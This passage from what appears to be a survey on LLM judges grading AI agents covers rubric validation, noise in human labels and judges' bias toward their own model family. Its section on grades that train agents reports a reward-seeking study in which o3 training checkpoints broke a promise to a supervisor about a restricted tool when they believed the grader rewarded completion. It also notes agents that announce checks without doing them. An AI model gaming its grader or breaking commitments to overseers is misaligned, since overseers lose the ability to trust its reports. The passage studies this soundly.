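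The final τ-bench rubric can also penalize good work, because it treats repeated lookups as a sign of failure and lowers the score for tool errors. Both may well correlate with failure in the training runs, but an agent that hits a timeout, retries once and finds another way would lose points despite handling the error well. Quinn and colleagues removed the five criteria one at a time. Without the tool-error criterion, the judge passed five failed runs instead of six, and removing any of three others changed none of the reported results. Criteria can evidently be selected for the rubric without contributing anything to its results.

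The remedy is to fit the rubric to different labels. The same rewriting procedure can use people's judgements of whether the agent told the truth or whether a retry was sensible. These labels would take more labour than outcomes, which a program can supply, because someone has to read the log.

Sanayei and colleagues have labels of this kind for 100 long runs by a personal assistant, with 2,586 human verdicts on separate criteria. Of these, 411 concern the process, such as whether the agent looked at a certain bank account before reporting a total. To avoid over-crediting, their judge, SAURON, uses only claims that pass a check against their source. A model searches the log and the final state of the environment and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A program compares exact values with the source, and a separate model call, given only the claim and the cited passage, checks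 claims that need interpretation. In the train run, a claim that the fare-rules tool had returned an answer would fail because the source contains a timeout.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, SAURON reached an F1 of 0.97 on unmet process criteria and 0.96 on unmet outcome criteria. Gandalf, a judge that inspects the environment but not the log, got 0.90 and 0.93. A judge that read only the agent's reply got 0.77 and 0.61. SAURON's figures are the highest for agreement with people in any of the tests so far, and the use of a current model only partly explains them. The criteria are concrete, so a judge can usually check them against a fact. The runs also come from an internal collection at Scale AI, where SAURON was developed. A high score on criteria such as whether the agent consulted the account first does not show that SAURON would agree with people about whether a plan was good.

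### The human grade is an estimate too

Human graders sometimes disagree with each other, although studies of judges usually treat the human label as the truth. When Lù and colleagues had another expert relabel one agent's WebArena runs, the two experts' success labels matched in 89.3% of them. Agreement can be far lower on process questions. In one case, two annotators judging whether an agent had followed its plan reached a kappa of 0.35.

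If a judge and a human grader are each right on 90% of pass-or-fail verdicts and err independently, they will agree on only 82% ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Treating the human labels as truth would then underrate the judge by eight percentage points. Shared mistakes, such as when the same confident closing message misleads both, raise agreement without improving accuracy.

Some human labels in TRAIL are inconsistent. In one case, an agent kept calling a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators placed the error at the tool's step for two of the calls and at the model's step for the next two, although the cause was the same. A judge that always placed the error at the model's step would be defensible, but it would be marked wrong on two of the four calls. Madvil and colleagues, who found the case, also point to error types that overlap, such as "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance".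 A judge could get a perfect score against such labels only by copying the annotators' habits.

Long logs make missed errors likely. The TRAIL annotators spent about 30 minutes on a research log and 40 on a coding log, and 40 minutes is too short to read 600,000 tokens. Much of that length is repeated history, but they must still have skimmed. Reviewers then spent about 80 more minutes on each log over four rounds. In the logs for which Deshpande and colleagues report figures, the review changed the labels of about 5% of spans, most often for wasteful repetition and hallucination. They take this as a sign of high agreement, but fewer than a third of spans contain an error, so the changes could affect up to a fifth of the error labels. The reviewers could also see the existing labels, and people are less likely to notice an omission when they are shown a finished answer.

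One response is to keep only the clear cases. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) starts from 2,790 annotated runs, finds errors in 1,890 and keeps 1,000 in which the log proves the error and the error's boundaries are stable. This makes the labels more dependable, but a judge's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would grade the ambiguous runs that were left out, where a team would most want help.

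### Validating a judge

Before trusting a judge on a particular agent, an evaluator has to run a small study of this kind. The sample should come from that agent's real logs and include enough faulty runs. If a judge catches 9 of 10 fabrications, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. If it catches 45 of 50, the range narrows to 79% to 96%. When only one run in twenty contains the fault, a random sample would need about 1,000 runs to supply 50 cases. It is more practical to add suspicious runs deliberately and keep them separate from a random sample.

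The random sample is still necessary for estimating false alarms. In another test, Sanayei and colleagues inserted faults into runs and compared them with clean copies. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean copies. At those rates, about 98% of flagged runs would be faulty if half of all runs were faulty, but about 72% would be if one run in twenty were.

Two people should then grade each run independently, without seeing the judge's grades or each other's. In *Counsel*, the annotators read the judge's critique and decided whether it was justified. This saves time, but it encourages them to agree with the judge and misses anything the judge overlooked. After grading, the two people can discuss their differences and settle on a final label, but the evaluator should keep the original grades, because the agreement between them shows how clear the criterion is. If two careful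 graders can't agree on whether a plan was efficient, the evaluator should rewrite the rubric before concluding that the judge is at fault.

The evaluator should report agreement separately for each criterion, along with missed faults and false alarms. An average across criteria would have hidden the GPT-4o mini judge's failure on side effects. Agreement also depends on how it is counted. Kuang and colleagues, for example, report over 96% agreement with people in one check of their judge and 85% in another.

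Adjusting the rubric after looking at disagreements fits it to those runs, so the final figures have to come from runs that played no part in the adjustment. The runs should be split by task, as in the RubricForge experiment, because two runs of the same task share most of their facts and a rubric can pick up details that don't carry over to other tasks. Held-out runs that have been used to choose between two rubrics no longer count as held out.

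Validating a judge against human graders takes a lot of time. The *Counsel* annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per run just to assess existing critiques. At that pace, two people grading 200 runs each would spend about 170 hours in total. A team can save time by validating only the criteria it intends to act on.

A measured level of agreement applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of log that were tested. In *Counsel*, lowering one model's reasoning effort raised its share of unjustified critiques from 16% to 41%. Qwen3's critiques were fully right 63% of the time on customer service but only 43% of the time on code. An evaluator should therefore keep the labelled runs and regrade them whenever the judge model, its settings, the rubric or the log preparation changes. The evaluator should also add labelled runs when the agent starts doing different work. If the grades shift, the agent's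 earlier runs should be regraded with the new judge too, so that a stricter judge isn't mistaken for a decline in the agent's performance.

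## Bias when one model grades another

A judge can agree with people on most runs and still be unfair to particular agents. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own model's output higher than the quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency applied to other models from the judge's developer or model line, as when a GPT-5 judge favours GPT-4o. Score-range bias applies whichever model did the work, but self-preference and family preference can change which agent scores higher. The risk is common because most judges come from the same few developers as the agents.

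### Why a high grade for a relative proves little

A Qwen judge may give its highest grades to a Qwen agent simply because that agent did the best work. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading one judge's grades can be. They had models from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answer 194 chat prompts and judge the answers in pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. No model judged its own answers, so any favouritism had to be towards other models in its family.

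The Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 percentage points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins, while judges from the other families gave them 54.4% on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the other families' judges. Qwen's answers were better than Yi's, so the judges' own shares alone make the Qwen judge look biased and the Yi judge look neutral. Awuni and colleagues also compared how each judge treated its own family and the others, but the result mostly measured the quality of the answers (a correlation of 0.95).

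Comparing judges on the same answers works here because every judge had the same number of wins to assign. With ordinary scores, a judge that scores every answer strictly can appear to underrate its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5. It still ranked them 2.22 places higher among eight candidates than the other judges did, because it marked its competitors' answers down by even more.

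### Crossing judges with agents

To separate favouritism from both quality and strictness, an evaluator needs judges from at least two families that grade the same work by agents from both. Let $s_{GD}$ be the score that a GPT judge gives a DeepSeek agent, and so on. The family effect is

$$F = (s_{GG} - s_{GD}) - (s_{DG} - s_{DD})$$

The first bracket is the GPT agent's lead according to the GPT judge, and the second is its lead according to the DeepSeek judge. A judge's strictness cancels within its bracket. Subtracting the second bracket from the first removes the true difference in quality and leaves the sum of each judge's preference for the agent from its own model family.

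Guan and colleagues had a second judge regrade five of the agents in ParaRecover, their benchmark for recovery from tool errors, and published the scores needed for this calculation.

| Agent | Level 1: GPT-4o judge | Level 1: DeepSeek judge | Level 2: GPT-4o judge | Level 2: DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.31 | 51.45 | 45.41 | 44.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 68.47 | 68.04 | 67.67 | 66.36 |
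| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 68.87 | 68.29 | 67.36 | 66.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.20 | 69.23 | 67.24 | 66.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.76 | 43.47 | 41.34 | 41.07 |

For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash, the family effect at Level 1 is

$$(52.31 - 68.47) - (51.45 - 68.04) = -16.16 + 16.59 = 0.43$$

and at Level 2 it is

$$(45.41 - 67.67) - (44.74 - 66.36) = -22.26 + 21.62 = -0.64$$

On a 100-point scale, the two judges together favoured their own model families by less than half a point at Level 1 and penalised them slightly at Level 2. The judges assigned only 13 of the 15 sub-scores, and code calculated the other two, which reduces the effect of any bias on the total. Counting only the judged criteria, the effects are about 0.50 at Level 1 and −0.74 at Level 2. Without error margins, we cannot tell whether either effect differs from zero. The DeepSeek judge was DeepSeek-V4-flash in thinking mode, so each judge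 was grading its own model, and the calculation tests self-preference as much as family preference.

Claude and Qwen, which have no related model on the panel, provide a baseline for working out which judge was responsible. At Level 1, the GPT-4o judge scored these two agents 0.13 points higher on average than the DeepSeek judge did. It scored GPT-4o 0.86 higher, so it may have favoured its own model a little. It also scored DeepSeek-V4-flash 0.43 higher, so the DeepSeek judge was, if anything, relatively hard on its own model. The same pattern appears at Level 2, where the DeepSeek judge's severity outweighs the GPT-4o judge's favouritism.

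Differences this small can still change a ranking. At Level 2, the DeepSeek judge ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, DeepSeek-V4-pro second and DeepSeek-V4-flash third, while the GPT-4o judge reversed that order. Family preference can't explain the reversal, since the DeepSeek judge ranked both DeepSeek models below Claude. Under either judge, the three agents scored within half a point of each other, so the benchmark doesn't establish which is best.

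### Studies that point different ways

Other studies find larger effects. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested seven agents on customer complaints. Without using tools, the agents had to find out what had happened from a simulated customer, who revealed the facts gradually, and offer a remedy. Four judges graded the conversations from 1 to 5. Ng and colleagues standardised each judge's scores to remove differences in strictness, then compared them with the average of the other three judges' scores for the same agent.

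All four judges favoured their own model: Llama 3.3 70B by 0.27 standard deviations, Qwen3-32B by 0.19, DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.15 and GPT-5 by 0.09. Given the spread of the scores, this is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Ng and colleagues describe it as a preference for the judge's own family, but GPT-5 was the only judge with other models from its family among the agents, and it didn't favour them. Its bias was 0.03 for GPT-4o, which is not significant, and −0.12 for GPT-4o mini. The result is therefore better evidence of self-preference than of family preference. Every judge still ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second.

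Ansari and colleagues found a stronger effect on rankings. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, and each model ranked all eight answers, which were not labelled with the model that wrote them. On average, a judge put its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with a patient, the effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

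The effect looks smaller in scores than in ranks. Averaging the published score differences over all eight judges, which cancels out how strict each judge is, gives a preference of 0.17 points for their own answers on a 0-to-5 scale. Several models wrote answers of similar quality, so a slight preference could move an answer up several ranks. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so in some cases a judge that ranked its own answer higher may have been right.

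Their data also point to family preference. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Each family had two models, so this figure mixes a judge's preference for its own answers ($a$) with its preference for the other model's answers ($b$), and Ansari and colleagues say that their analysis can't separate the two. An estimate is possible, however, if the figure gives both judges equal weight. One of the seven outside judges in the 1.22 figure was also a relative, so

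$$a - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22 \qquad \frac{a + b}{2} = 1.27$$

This gives about 1.4 places for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for those of its related model. If this is right, these judges favoured a related model almost as much as themselves, whereas GPT-5 in the complaint study did not favour related models at all.

In the chat study by Awuni and colleagues, judges from all four model families favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. To check whether those models' answers were actually better, the researchers used 248 comparisons on which two human annotators had agreed. Adding the human verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the family effect (the coefficient went from 0.37 to 0.38). The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), so the check could have missed small differences in quality.

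Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by removing the models' own writing. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 pre-written sentences, then scored all the sets on a seven-point scale without being told which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's sets highly.

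After adjusting for quality and strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.00 (95% CI −0.05 to 0.06) when Chae and colleagues left out two judges that gave almost every set similar scores. The average effect was also not significant when they kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. But the effect varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, so an average of zero doesn't mean that each judge was fair.

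Chae and colleagues then told the judges which model had made each choice, sometimes falsely. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually chosen them. They repeated the experiment with research proposals graded from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

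A judge can also be biased against its own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose another model's answer in both orders. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, by 31 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most, by 23 points.

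| Source | Material graded | Tools used | Preference for own model or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Agents' revised plans and explanations | Simulated | 0.43 and −0.64 points out of 100, two judges combined |
| Ng and colleagues | Agents' complaint conversations | None | 0.09 to 0.27 standard deviations |
| Ansari and colleagues | Medical answers and consultations | None | 1.22 places for answers, about 0.6 for consultations |
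| Awuni and colleagues | Chat answers | None | 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points |
| Chae and colleagues | Choices of story elements | None | No significant average without labels |
| Yang and colleagues | Chat answers | None | −23 to 31 percentage points |

### What may reconcile the results

Familiar wording probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable the answers were to each judge. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from another model in its family as to each token of an answer from a different family. Adding this measure to their statistical model cut the family coefficient by 61%. This drop doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because the qualities that make an answer predictable to a judge may also be ones it scores highly. But familiarity would explain why self-preference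 disappeared in the story experiment, where every model chose from the same sentences.

Chae and colleagues doubt this explanation. Each model had recognisable habits in which story elements it chose, and a simple program could identify the model behind a set of choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They argue that a judge should therefore have found its own choices familiar, and that the preference disappeared with better control for quality. However, a familiar choice of story elements isn't the same as familiar prose. Awuni and colleagues, and Ansari and colleagues, also compared different judges on the same answers and still found a preference.

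The result also depends on which judges a study uses. Yang and colleagues found that some judges favour their own output and others are biased against it, so a study with four judges could easily find self-preference in all of them, and another could find no average effect. The ParaRecover scores may combine a judge that slightly favours its own output with one that does the opposite.

Concrete criteria could also reduce the influence of a judge's own preferences. For example, ParaRecover grades whether a plan changes only what is necessary, while the medical judges graded broad qualities such as clinical utility. When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric, self-preference hardly changed (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions), so the broad criteria evidently did little to reduce it. Nobody has yet compared broad and concrete criteria on the same agent runs with a crossed set of judges.

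ParaRecover is the only one of these benchmarks in which the agents used tools, and its tools were simulated. The complaint study is the next closest to agent work. Across the two, judges' bias toward their own model ranged from unmeasurable to about 7% of the scale. This bias will probably matter when scores are close and seldom otherwise, but a particular judge's bias may be far from the average.

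### Length, tone and written reasoning

Judges may also react to features of the writing, such as length, regardless of which model produced it. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and in six-turn consultations the difference was 3.00 places. In the complaint study, by contrast, agents that wrote twice as many words in a conversation scored about 0.2 points lower overall with the GPT-5 judge, and about 0.4 points lower for how they treated the customer.

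In both results, the judge may have reacted to something other than length. A longer medical answer can cover more, and completeness was one of the criteria. A complaint conversation may run long because the agent keeps failing to solve the problem. To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator could pad some logs with sentences that add no information and have the judge grade the original and padded versions. Family preference stayed about the same when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, so length doesn't seem to explain it.

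A confident tone is a plausible cause of over-crediting, but none of these studies varied tone separately. To test this in the train run, an evaluator could prepare two closing messages that make the same supported claim: "Your ticket is refundable according to the search results" and "From the search results, I believe your ticket is refundable". A judge of factual accuracy should give both the same grade. Both messages must be equally justified, because a judge would be right to penalise an agent for sounding certain about a fare rule it never checked.

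An agent's written reasoning can also sway its judge.

### When the grades train the agent

An agent can also adapt to the judge. If a developer uses process grades as rewards in training, the agent may learn to do good work or just to do whatever earns good grades. These are hard to tell apart because both produce the same behaviour as long as the judge rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt would be unreliable as a measure, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such prompt as a trap and wrote the code the user wanted.

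They therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One copy of a model learned that its grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same test, and the difference in behaviour showed how far the model followed the grader. The comparison matters because the documents could change a model's behaviour merely by drawing attention to honesty.

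In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The models tested were checkpoints from OpenAI's training of o3, saved before any safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

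The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while the models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The training rewarded capabilities in general, so these results don't show what would happen if the reward were a judge's process grade. They come from checkpoints, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

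These biases still matter for process grading, because an agent can satisfy a judge's preferences more easily than it can learn the behaviour the rubric is meant to encourage. A rubric that rewards checking before acting might teach an agent to announce checks without doing them. If the judge prefers the style of its own model family, the agent may learn that style too. Højmark and colleagues warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a good score no longer distinguishes a reward-seeking model from one that would behave well without a grader.

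When an agent is trained on a judge's grades, keeping some measures out of the reward helps to reveal whether the judge is rewarding superficial signs of care. Guan and colleagues kept task completion out of the reward when they trained an agent on ParaRecover grades. Grading the trained agent with a second judge is a weaker test, because both judges may reward the same superficial signs.

### Remedies

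**Judges from other families** keep an agent from being graded by its own model, but they aren't neutral. In the complaint study, the DeepSeek judge favoured GPT-5 by 0.13 standard deviations and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.12, nearly as much as it favoured its own model. The Llama judge marked GPT-5 down by 0.22. To compare two agents, an evaluator can use several judges related to neither and check whether their rankings agree. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, those judges are Llama and Qwen, and both ranked GPT-5 higher. If a leaderboard includes agents from every major developer, no judge is unrelated to all of them, so the evaluator may need different judges for different comparisons.

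**Panels** dilute a judge's preference for its own model. If one judge in a panel of four favours its own model by 0.27 standard deviations, the panel's mean shifts by about 0.07. An agent with no related judge on the panel, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in the complaint study, gets no such bonus. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise results changed when they replaced a panel balanced between model families with one in which a judge was related to one of the candidates. Not all of those changes were favouritism, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results. Averaging also can't correct mistakes that the judges share.

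**Hiding model names** did not reduce self-preference in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues regraded 200 questions with the model's name beside each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A difference in labels may explain why this seems to contradict the label experiment by Chae and colleagues. The label "Your own selection" explicitly identifies the work as the judge's own, but a judge may not recognize "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name.

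Removing such labels is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. It matters most when an agent's software has a model review its own work and the prompt labels the work as its own. An evaluator should also delete model names from the log, including those in the fields that record each call, though the agent's style will still be visible to the judge.

**Comparing answers criterion by criterion** can reduce self-preference in some judges. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria and decide by majority, instead of scoring each answer separately. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, which improved by 69.9%. The other three improved by about 10% to 20%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Shuffling the criteria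 in a rubric addresses a different problem and does not reduce self-preference.

**Checks by code** give the same result whichever model wrote the log, and the judge's preferences can't affect them. In ParaRecover, the two sub-scores computed by code were identical under both judges, so they could not contribute to the family effect. However, code can't be used to judge whether a diagnosis was sensible.

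**Human-graded samples** can correct a judge's average for each agent. People grade a random sample of the agent's runs, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average grade on all runs:

$$\text{corrected mean} = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} - (\bar{J}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{H}_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar{J}$ is the judge's mean grade and $\bar{H}$ is the mean human grade. Each agent needs its own correction, because a single correction would remove the judge's strictness but not its favouritism. Ng and colleagues compared their candidate judges with people on 200 conversations, but they reported the errors for all agents together. Their comparison supports the choice of GPT-5 as the main judge, but it doesn't show whether people agreed with the grades GPT-5 gave its own conversations.

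None of these studies tested the correction against self-preference, and doing the correction well would probably take a lot of human grading. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. With 100 human-graded runs for each of two agents, the corrected difference between them would have a margin of error of about 0.22 points, as large as many of the biases in the complaint study. Halving the margin would take 400 runs per agent. At 20 to 30 minutes a run, grading all 800 would take one person roughly 270 to 400 hours. A team with fewer human grades could reserve them for agents whose scores are close, and treat any lead smaller than the margin of error as a tie.
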